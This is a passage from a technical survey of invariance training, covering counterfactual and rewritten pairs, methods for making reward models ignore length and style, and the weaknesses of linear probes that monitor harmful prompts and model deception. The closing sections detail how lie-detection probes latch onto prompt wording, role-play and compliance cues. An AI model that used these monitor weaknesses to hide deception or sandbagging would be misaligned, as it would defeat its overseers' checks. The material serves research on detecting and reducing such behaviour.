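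Rewritten pairs also balance useful features that the editors leave unchanged. Changing "a wonderful film with sharp dialogue" to "a terrible film with sharp dialogue" makes "sharp dialogue" look uninformative, although it is a sign of a positive review. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a linear model much like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues to work out when such edits help.

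The two versions in the other kind of pair differ only in presentation, and training requires them to get the same score. Bai and colleagues give the example of one patient X-rayed on two machines. They prove that if environments differ only in features that don't cause the label, the predictor with the best worst-case loss gives both versions the same output.

Length may be one of the causes of a preference label, in which case this theorem doesn't apply. But requiring equal scores doesn't use the labels, so it can remove length from the score even if every annotator prefers long responses. IRM can't remove length in that case.

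### What each pair removes

For a linear score w·x, let d be the difference between the features of the two versions. The scores are equal exactly when

w·d = 0.

Suppose the features are correctness, length, bulleted format and warm tone, in that order.

| Edit | d | What equal scores require |
|---|---|---|
| Add padding | (0, 1, 0, 0) | no weight on length |
| Add bullets | (0, 0, 1, 0) | no weight on format |
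| Add padding and bullets | (0, 1, 1, 0) | weights on length and format that cancel |

None of these pairs constrains tone. A score with weights (1, 0, 0, 5) passes all three, although tone counts five times as much as correctness. If every pair adds padding and bullets together, a score can reward length by 0.5 and penalise bullets by 0.5 and still pass, because the two effects cancel. Padding without bullets would then raise the score. Adding more pairs that make the same change doesn't help, because they all impose the same constraint.

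Removing n spurious directions therefore takes n pairs with independent differences. IRM needs a similar number of environments, n + 1, in the linear analysis by Rosenfeld and colleagues. But each environment is a whole labelled dataset, and the correlations must vary across environments in the right way, while a pair is two texts that may not need a label. If a probe's activations reflect presentation in a hundred directions, a hundred suitable pairs are much easier to get than 101 suitable datasets.

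Real pairs also differ in ways that nobody intended. Each accidental difference adds a constraint, and with as many independent differences as features, only a score of zero satisfies them all. To deal with this, Bai and colleagues' noisy counterfactual matching finds the r directions in which the pairs differ most, removes them from the inputs and then trains normally. If r is too small, some shortcuts remain, and if it is too large, the method removes useful features. In a simulation with 20 spurious features, 20 perfect pairs were enough to match a model trained on the test environment. Performance held up with slightly noisy pairs but fell with very noisy ones.

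They also tested the method on CLIP features and selected every model without test data. The results, in per cent, show how much the quality of the pairs matters:

| Method | Colored MNIST, reversed | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 9.3 | 78.1 |
| IRM | 11.8 | 70.7 |
| Matching random pairs | 17.6 | 26.9 |
| Matching nearest neighbours | 64.9 | 52.1 |
| Matching constructed pairs | 69.3 | 81.2 |

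On Colored MNIST with constructed pairs, selecting on test data raised accuracy only from 69.3% to 71.4%. The pairs supplied information about colour that ordinary validation data lack, so they largely solved the selection problem that made IRM fail. On Waterbirds, nearest neighbours were often birds that looked different, so requiring equal scores for them removed features of the bird along with the background. The result was 26 points worse than plain training.

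### Enforcing pairs in a whole network

Surner and colleagues use pairs to train the whole network. Each step of Invariance Pair Guidance starts with a corrective update, which brings the two versions' contributions to the output closer together and keeps items with different labels apart. The network then gets an ordinary update on the task. If the network classifies too many pairs inconsistently, the method shrinks this second update so that it can't undo the correction.

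On a version of Waterbirds where every training bird had a matching background, 124 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3%. Group balancing can't work there because two of the four groups are empty. On Colored MNIST, the method reached 67.6% with 40 pairs and 72.8% with 1,208. Surner and colleagues tuned the method on data from the reversed environment, so the 72.8% isn't directly comparable with the 69.3% from Bai and colleagues.

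How the pair constraint was enforced also mattered. When Surner and colleagues applied the task loss and the pair loss without adjusting their relative strength, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 10.2%. Ordinary pair and invariance penalties can evidently fail in the same way.

The gain was smaller on the celebrity faces, where worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%. Group DRO reached 88.9%. The pairs came from an image-editing model that had to change a person's gender without changing their hair colour. The edits left visible artefacts and sometimes changed related features such as hairstyle.

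### Rewrites on demand

Pairs used to require a human editor or a second measurement. A language model can now shorten a response, remove its bullets or make it warmer within seconds. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results, for about $60 in total. Developers can afford separate pairs for each aspect of presentation, as the linear count requires, and can also produce substance edits for the two-sided test.

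Some rewrites change the substance by accident. A model asked to shorten medical advice might drop "do not take this with alcohol", and training on that pair would train the score to be the same with or without the warning.

Rewriters also make changes they weren't asked to make. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever it had been asked to change. Suppose a pair is meant to make the score ignore length, but the rewriter corrects typos as well as lengthening the response. If the score rightly takes off 0.5 for typos, the longer version gains 0.5 from the correction. The two versions can then get equal scores only if the score also takes off 0.5 for length, so the pair creates a length penalty.

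### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, estimates how much an attribute affects a reward model's score even when the rewrites are imperfect. For the attribute "long", it works as follows:

1. Label each response as long or short.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the result back to the original length.
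4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

The original response's score is never used. To see why this helps, suppose that the score is a sum g + h, where g depends on the attribute and on content that the rewriter leaves alone, and h depends on what the rewriter may alter, such as typos. Comparing a long original with its short rewrite gives

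g(long) − g(short) + h(original) − h(rewritten).

The last two terms are the error. Comparing the two rewrites replaces h(original) with another h(rewritten), so the error averages out to zero.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly gives zero. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, but RATE's stayed near zero.

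Reber and colleagues used RATE to measure the effect of length on the scores of several leading reward models of the time, and found a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses showed. They suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, since Fein and colleagues found a clear preference for padded solutions in an older reward model. But a language model had added the padding in a single rewrite, so other changes it made may have contributed to that preference.

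RATE could also help with training data. Two rewrites of the same response both contain the rewriter's unintended changes, so they should make a better matched pair than an original and its rewrite.

The correction assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Rewriting for length can easily violate the first assumption. If the model adds a useful example when it lengthens a response and deletes one when it shortens a response, the long rewrite always contains more substance. Suppose the example adds 0.3 points to the score and length itself adds nothing. RATE's estimate of the length effect will then be 0.3, however many responses the developer averages over. Someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites to catch this, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that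 judging their quality is ultimately subjective.

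## Reward models trained to ignore style and length

Researchers have used easy rewrites to test reward models as well as to train them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. They used 28 kinds of alteration that should not change which response is better, then checked whether leading reward models still ranked the pairs correctly. Some alterations were noise, such as typos or extra spaces around punctuation. Others were meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the wrong code.

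Accuracy fell for models of all sizes, often to below the 50% expected from guessing. The model that scored highest on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

The original benchmark also contains a shortcut. In every mathematics item, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%. A developer choosing between reward models on the original items could not have told whether a model was rewarding correct answers or boxed ones.

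RM-Bench, another test, varies style separately from correctness. In its easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the wrong response does. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists results for a dozen existing reward models. One of them, a Bradley-Terry model built on Qwen2, ranks 90.7% of the easy pairs correctly but only 34.5% of the hard ones. A model would get these figures if it chose the more elaborate response on 56% of pairs regardless of correctness and was right on 79% of the rest.

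### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for shortcuts other than length and format, which developers already know about. They trained the same small reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset of a preference dataset, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and held out of five. If the model ranks a pair correctly only when it has trained on that pair, it has memorised the pair instead of learning a rule that covers it. They then checked which properties of the responses and users predicted memorisation.

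In one dataset, 21 different chat models wrote the responses to users' first messages, and the identity of the model was among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred. The reward models learned to recognise the style of the chat models that people usually preferred, and ranked unseen pairs by that style. They had to memorise the cases where a usually weaker model won.

In the second dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but almost all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models were memorising a trait of that wave.

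Length followed the same pattern as model identity. On unseen pairs the reward models favoured the longer or more complex response, and they memorised the exceptions, including some pairs where a one-word answer was preferred. Pairs where a refusal was preferred were also exceptions, because the models had learned to favour compliant responses. These statistical associations don't prove what the models compute, and the estimates are noisy because they rest on five held-out runs per pair. A larger model from the same family gave similar results.

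The findings matter for invariance training in two ways. First, the pairs the models memorised most were those where users had a strong preference, and training widened the score gaps on these pairs. The IRMv1 penalty almost disappears when score gaps on the training data are wide. Second, the 21-model dataset contains two natural environments, the first-message pairs and the later pairs. In the later pairs, both responses come from the same chat model, so a model's style can't predict which one wins. A developer could compare the two environments to expose the shortcut.

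### Penalising the difference between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained more robust reward models, using the matched pairs described in the previous section. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response y into ỹ and minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating and α is 10. As a control, they trained another model on the same paraphrases but treated them as ordinary extra examples with the original ratings. This separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of having more data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered items, then on altered ones.

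| RewardBench subset | Plain training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

On altered items, the model trained with the penalty scored higher than the control in all four subsets, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Both models had the same data, so this gain comes from the penalty. The model trained with the penalty also scored higher on these items than the one with plain training in every subset except Safety.

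Accuracy on the unaltered items was 1.7 to 5.7 points lower with the penalty than with plain training. Wu and colleagues mainly report the drop between unaltered and altered items, which makes the method look better than it is. On Chat Hard, the penalty cut this drop from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of the improvement came from doing worse on the unaltered items. They say that high scores on the original benchmark may partly reflect overfitting. That is plausible for Reasoning, given the boxes, but it doesn't explain Safety, where accuracy fell on both kinds of item. The training data had no examples specifically about safety.

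A simple calculation suggests why the penalty can hurt. Suppose the score depends on one feature with variance 1, and the feature's values in the original and the paraphrase have a correlation of ρ. If plain training gives the feature a weight of c, the penalised weight is

c / (1 + 2α(1 − ρ)).

With α at 10, a stylistic feature that paraphrasing changes a lot (ρ = 0.5) keeps an eleventh of its weight, but a substantive feature that the paraphraser preserves quite well (ρ = 0.95) still loses half. When the penalty is strong, small mistakes in the rewrites therefore greatly reduce the weight on substance, and the weight on the stylistic feature never quite reaches zero.

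The penalty also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. On Reasoning, the average accuracy loss under those alterations fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the loss under paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. The penalty may have helped there by making the score less sensitive to wording in general.

### Removing the correlation with length

Other methods leave the responses alone and try to make the score statistically unrelated to a named attribute. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, both computed from the same features. The sum of the two has to predict the human preferences, and an extra loss shapes how they share the work:

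|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length).

The loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows length exactly. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

*ODIN* plots each policy's win rate, as decided by a judge model, against the average length of its responses. At a given length, policies trained with ODIN generally won more often than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter were tuned over a wider range of settings, including explicit length penalties and limits on the reward. This is good evidence that the method reduces padding without simply making the policy worse.

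The method can overcorrect, though. Take the earlier Gaussian example, in which correctness Z and length S have a correlation of 0.6 but padding has no effect on correctness. If annotators judge only correctness, the two outputs

r_Q = Z − 0.6S and r_L = 0.6S

add up to exactly Z, and the extra loss is at its minimum too. (This leaves aside an optional term that keeps the two outputs orthogonal.) Discarding r_L then leaves a score that takes off 0.6 for every standard deviation of length. If annotators also have a real bias of 0.5S towards length, r_L becomes 1.1S and r_Q is the same as before. So the method does remove the annotators' bias, but it also removes whatever length says about quality.

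In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort responses into bins by length and use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to penalise differences between the bins' score distributions. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

Their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, shows why the choice matters. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of each chosen response with probability 80% and each rejected response with probability 20%. A perfect score, which gives every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, would average 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without, so the unconditional penalty would penalize it. Subtracting 0.6 whenever the phrase appears would make the averages equal, but it would also lower the scores of responses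 that agree with a user who is right. The conditional penalty doesn't penalize the perfect score, because that score is constant among chosen responses and among rejected ones.

Ye and colleagues address several attributes at once in a method called PRISM. They measure a response's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and have GPT-4o rate attributes such as sycophancy, tone, creativity and helpfulness. One part of the loss penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each attribute across a batch of responses. Helpfulness is an odd attribute to include, since it is part of what most reward models are meant to measure.

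The other part uses a kernel K, which is close to 1 when two responses have similar attributes and close to 0 when they differ. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − λ₁K).

This slightly raises the target gap between responses that are alike in style, where the attributes can't explain the preference. The idea is sensible, but λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments, so the kernel can multiply a pair's influence on training by at most e^0.1, an increase of about 10%. Any effect on shortcuts must therefore come mostly from the correlation penalty.

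### Zero correlation with the bias still there

Penalties computed across a whole batch can fail in a way that is specific to reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses that share a prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss. A network can therefore reduce the correlation between score and length by shifting all the scores for a prompt together, without changing how it ranks the responses to that prompt.

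Suppose a batch contains a factual question with answers of 20 and 40 words, and an essay prompt with answers of 400 and 420 words:

| Response | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, shorter | 20 | 0 |
| Factual, longer | 40 | 1 |
| Essay, shorter | 400 | −0.05 |
| Essay, longer | 420 | 0.95 |

The correlation between score and length is almost exactly zero, even though the longer response scores a full point higher for both prompts. An MMD penalty with one bin for short responses and one for long ones would also be close to zero. A penalty on score differences within each prompt would detect this one-point gap.

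The results for PRISM are similar. Ye and colleagues report that its rewards had correlations close to zero with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench, while those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same base correlated strongly with length. But PRISM got 90.6% of the easy pairs right and 46.9% of the hard ones. By the same calculation as before, a model that followed style on 44% of pairs would produce that gap. The figure for Skywork's reward model, which also builds on Llama-3.1-8B, is 42%. PRISM had the highest overall average in the comparison, at 71.0% against Skywork's 70.1%, but the gain did not come from ignoring style. PRISM's published scores are also inconsistent, because they average 73.1% by subject and 71.3% by difficulty when the two averages should be equal.

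### Splitting the representation

Decorrelation requires the developer to name each attribute in advance. CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, is meant to avoid this. It splits the language model's final activations into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. Training adds three pressures:

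- A second output tries to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the network learns to make that prediction fail.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original activations from the two parts together.
- An information penalty limits how much each part can hold.

This objective doesn't ensure that spurious features such as length are stored in the part labeled "non-causal". If length predicts preferences in the training data, the second output can use it, so training pushes the network to remove length from the non-causal part. The decoder still needs that information, so it will probably end up in the causal part. Only the information penalty counteracts this, and it also applies to useful features. Yang and colleagues prove that the right features can be identified, but their proof assumes several environments and a representation independent of them, and the training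 procedure uses neither. As Lin and colleagues showed for inferred environments, pooled data alone can't determine which feature is spurious.

In experiments, CausalRM nevertheless ranked responses more accurately than plain training did, by 1.7 to 2.6 points. The gain held for mathematics and dialogue, on both familiar data and new datasets. Removing the second output lowered accuracy on the new mathematics datasets from 85.6% to 81.5%, below the 83.0% achieved with plain training.

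A likely explanation is that CausalRM becomes robust by relying on many features, so that no single shortcut decides the score. This explanation comes from work on excessive invariance, where Jacobsen and colleagues used a similar second classifier to make the main one rely on more of the relevant evidence.

Yang and colleagues tested this directly by changing only the final answer in mathematical solutions:

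| Reward model | Score falls when a correct answer becomes wrong (%) | Score rises when a wrong answer becomes correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.0 | 63.7 |
| InfoRM | 29.1 | 27.6 |
| CausalRM | 86.1 | 86.6 |

InfoRM, an earlier method, relies on an information penalty and does not split the representation. Changing only the answer in a solution tests substance separately from style and length, but it leaves the working inconsistent with the new answer. A good reward model could detect either the wrong answer or the inconsistency.

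The test of presentation is weaker. Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. But the solutions answer different problems, so these averages also reflect any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a given prompt. Padding each solution and scoring it again would have measured length bias more directly.

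### Training on rewritten answers

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) put both kinds of matched pair into the training data. Their method, CROME, first has a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model trains on the original and the rewrite, with the better one marked as preferred.

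The presentation pairs don't require anyone to list shortcuts. CROME takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. For a score difference Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

Neither answer is useful for the new question, so a longer or better formatted one should not score higher. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

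This removes a preference for length that applies to every question, but not one that applies only to relevant answers. Suppose the score is relevance × (correctness + length), where relevance is 0 if the answer is unrelated to the question and 1 otherwise. This score gives every irrelevant answer 0 and passes all the tie examples, but it still rewards padding in relevant answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a similar predictor, which behaves well only in the regions where training checks it.

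CROME's measured gains were among the largest of any method here. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and each response scored separately, average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% for plain training, 83.5% for RRM (an earlier method that adds comparisons which don't depend on the question) and 85.5% for CROME. CROME's improvement over plain training was largest on Safety, from 69.3% to 84.1%. On Chat Hard, it also beat plain training but was 3.3 points behind RRM.

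CROME also did better on a reconstruction of reWordBench, although it had not trained on those alterations. The next table comes from a version in which the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the rewrites and the reward model received both responses together.

| Method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
| CROME | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

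CROME is 3.2 points more accurate than RRM on altered items and 2.6 points more accurate on unaltered ones, so most of its advantage over RRM is higher accuracy in general rather than extra resistance to the alterations. It improves on plain training in both respects.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained versions with other kinds of presentation pair, and one that trained only on changes in quality. All the versions with presentation pairs did better than the quality-only one, which is the most direct evidence that training for invariance helped beyond the extra quality comparisons. Pairs that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best pairs came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style.

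The reward models were then used to pick the best of several responses, and GPT-4 judged the picks. With four candidates, CROME's pick beat the plainly trained model's pick 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time. With 32 candidates, it won 45% of the time and lost 22%. CROME won about twice as often as it lost in both cases, so its higher win rate with 32 candidates reflects fewer ties rather than a larger advantage under stronger selection.

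### Four questions about the comparisons

DomainBed showed how much of a method's apparent gain can come from unequal tuning. The same concern raises four questions about reward models: whether the baseline with ordinary training had the same data and tuning, whether the tests used the same attributes that training targeted, how the developers chose their settings, and whether anyone checked how the model responds to substance.

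| Method | Plain training on equal terms? | Tested on the targeted attributes? | Choice of settings | Response to substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | Yes on data, through the control | Mostly on others | Penalty strength of 10 | Ranking accuracy only |
| ODIN | Same preferences, larger policy search for plain training | Yes, length | Results shown across many settings | Judged through the policy |
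| MMD penalty | Same preferences, plus a recorded attribute | Yes | Published settings, in the comparison by Yang and colleagues | Ranking accuracy only, in that comparison |
| PRISM | No, it also used ratings from GPT-4o | Yes, for the correlations | Fixed schedule without specific tuning | Ranking accuracy only |
| CausalRM | Same preferences, published settings for rival methods | No attribute named in training | Near the best values on the test datasets | Yes, with edited answers |
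| CROME | No, it also used a language model's rewrites | Mostly on others | Equal weight for ties and preferences | Trained on it, then tested by ranking accuracy |

The extra information matters most for CROME and PRISM. In CROME, a stronger language model decides which rewritten answer is better, so the reward model learns some of that model's judgement along with any invariance. Using the weaker Gemma-3-27B reduces this concern, but it is still much larger than the reward model. A fairer baseline would be a reward model trained in the ordinary way on the same number of comparisons, labelled by the same language model. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for its closest plain baseline, which has the same base model and appears to use the same collection of preference data. However, PRISM also used GPT-4o ratings, which the baseline did not have. Another regularised reward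 model scored 87.0% without those ratings.

Tuning is the main concern with CausalRM. Yang and colleagues ran rival methods at those methods' published settings, but CausalRM's settings lie close to the peak of accuracy curves measured on the same seven mathematics datasets used for the results. If they chose the settings from those curves, they tuned on the test data, which DomainBed calls test-environment validation. The comparison with InfoRM is especially uneven. InfoRM's information penalty had a strength of 0.1, but CausalRM used 0.001, and CausalRM's own accuracy fell at 0.01. The two scales may not be identical, but the strengths differ by a factor of 100, so InfoRM might have done much better with a weaker penalty.

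The paraphrase experiment gives the cleanest estimate of what an invariance penalty adds. The penalty's gains over the control were fairly small, at 0.5 to 3.1 points. ODIN's comparison was also fair to plain training, or even tilted in its favor, but it covers only length.

### Real gains and observed failures

Invariance methods helped most when researchers deliberately added a strong shortcut to the training data. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase came before 30% of the responses in each group. The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent.

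| Method | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN, told about the phrase | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty, told about the phrase | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM, not told | 70.6 | 61.2 |

Plain training reached 70.6% on the familiar datasets with no planted phrase. If the test phrases were placed independently, exactly one response had the phrase in 42% of the pairs. A model that always preferred that response would be right about half the time on those pairs, and if it still got 70.6% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 62%. Plain training did slightly worse than this, so the model probably depended on the phrase almost completely. The two penalties recovered most of the loss on familiar data. This agrees with the hospital experiments, where invariance methods beat plain training only when plain training relied entirely on the shortcut.

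The same two penalties improved accuracy much less when the mathematics data had its natural length differences. ODIN raised accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8% on familiar datasets and from 83.0% to 83.2% on new ones, while the MMD penalty raised it to 69.3% and 83.6%. Ordinary reward models in this experiment gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual length bias. Length may do little harm to rankings in this data, which would leave little to gain from removing its influence on the scores.

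InfoRM is the clearest recorded failure of a reward model that ignored too much. It responded correctly to a changed final answer in fewer than 30% of cases. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the policy's accuracy on familiar mathematics problems fell from 66.9% to 48.0%, partly because many solutions stopped before giving a final answer in the required format. With plain training, the policy reached 67.8%. A policy has little reason to give a final answer if the reward model barely reacts to it. Because the tuning was uneven, though, this may be a failure of one setting rather than of the method.

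Two other failures have appeared in experiments. The paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered items in every subset, and PRISM's rankings still depended heavily on style after its correlations had fallen to almost zero.

The overcorrection in ODIN and the loophole in CROME are so far only predictions from simple models. Applying the length edits from the two-sided test to relevant answers would reveal both. A reward model with ODIN's predicted fault would penalize added repetition and give too little credit for adding a needed step, while one with CROME's loophole would reward both additions.

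## Probes and text monitors across changed settings

A reward model compares responses to the same prompt, but a probe or monitor scores each input on its own, often with the same threshold for short questions, long documents and role-play. A change of setting can therefore cause false alarms on harmless inputs as well as missed harmful ones. Many papers on probes report only the AUC, which doesn't show how many errors of each kind a given threshold produces.

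### How a dataset's wording gets into a probe

The simplest linear probe subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

w = mean(x | positive) − mean(x | negative).

The score of a new input is w·x. Suppose that lying shifts the activations by 1 along one direction, and that the instruction to lie, which appears in every positive training example, shifts them by 3 along another. The probe's weights are 1 and 3. An unprompted lie scores 1, while an honest response to a role-play prompt that produces half the instruction's shift scores 4.5. Logistic regression is a more careful way to set the weights, but it also uses whatever separates the two classes.

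In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate ordinary instructions from one of two collections of harmful prompts, then tested them on other datasets. The probes were almost perfect within the training datasets, but they missed between 57% and 100% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two other harmful collections. They raised false alarms on 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, a new harmless collection, and on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words. Probes on larger models did no better.

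Sentence form may explain some of the misses. The harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while the harmless ones and the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly instructions. A probe that partly separates questions from instructions would miss harmful instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy within the original datasets, so a high score there doesn't require recognizing harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models can evidently classify the prompts, but this doesn't prove that a linear probe could read the answer from the activations at the end of the prompt.

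### Deception probes and the prompts that train them

For deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried in 2025 to remove differences in content by using the same text in both classes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Take a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's response under two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one.
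3. Record the activations at every token of the response except the last five, so that the sentence stops before it becomes true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which system prompt the model received.

The original probes reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). They also flagged some honest responses, and later work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play.

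Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B and varied four parts of the recipe. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

The result doesn't establish their conclusion that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Only the system prompt differs between the classes, so changing it changes the contrast that the probe learns, whereas the facts are the same in both classes and largely cancel out. A probe that had learned only the wording of the instruction would depend on the prompt just as strongly.

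They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and other pairs that varied the phrasing. Across ten test datasets, the default probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721, and choosing the best deception type separately for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest improvement was on a test of whether models state known facts under pressure to lie. The default probe scored 0.374 on this test, worse than guessing, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

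The 0.108 is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose each probe by its results on the test data. But some of the advantage is real. The probe that did best of the 16 on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets that were each built around one type of deception, the probe for that type beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases. However, probes trained directly on each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, far above any transferred probe.

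One example suggests what the default probe had learned. A system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, but the model gave a truthful answer about software problems in the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies did not.

### Role-play, likelihood and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this kind of error systematically. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would normally say, even when the role calls for it. Under the usual definition, these responses are not lies.

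In the first test, each response kept its own system prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role-play prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer under the same role-play prompt. They also built three datasets in which truth runs against a possible shortcut:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
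- Private belief: the model plays a character who believes something false but has no instruction to say it.
- Compliance: the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

The AUCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC of 1 means true answers always ranked as more truthful than false ones, and 0 means the reverse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed the first two probes.

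| What differed between the training classes | Own prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Private belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with or without a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
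| True or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True or false simple fact in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The researchers' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A low score in the second column is hard to interpret, because a probe that followed the character's beliefs would also rank the answers in reverse. The compliance column is easier to interpret. An AUC of 0.032 there means the probe rated "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" in about 97% of comparisons. This probe had trained on almost 130,000 responses whose prompts gave no clue to the label, so neither the dataset's size nor matched prompts had removed the shortcut.

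The successful probe is trained on simple facts and their negations, like an earlier design, and also on questions that the model is instructed in the system prompt to answer incorrectly. For those questions, the false answer is both compliant and more likely. This is the balancing strategy described earlier.

Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from both. The role-play result is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters and the AUC stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models. Other shortcuts probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three shortcut tests but only 0.171 when both answers had the same role-play prompt.

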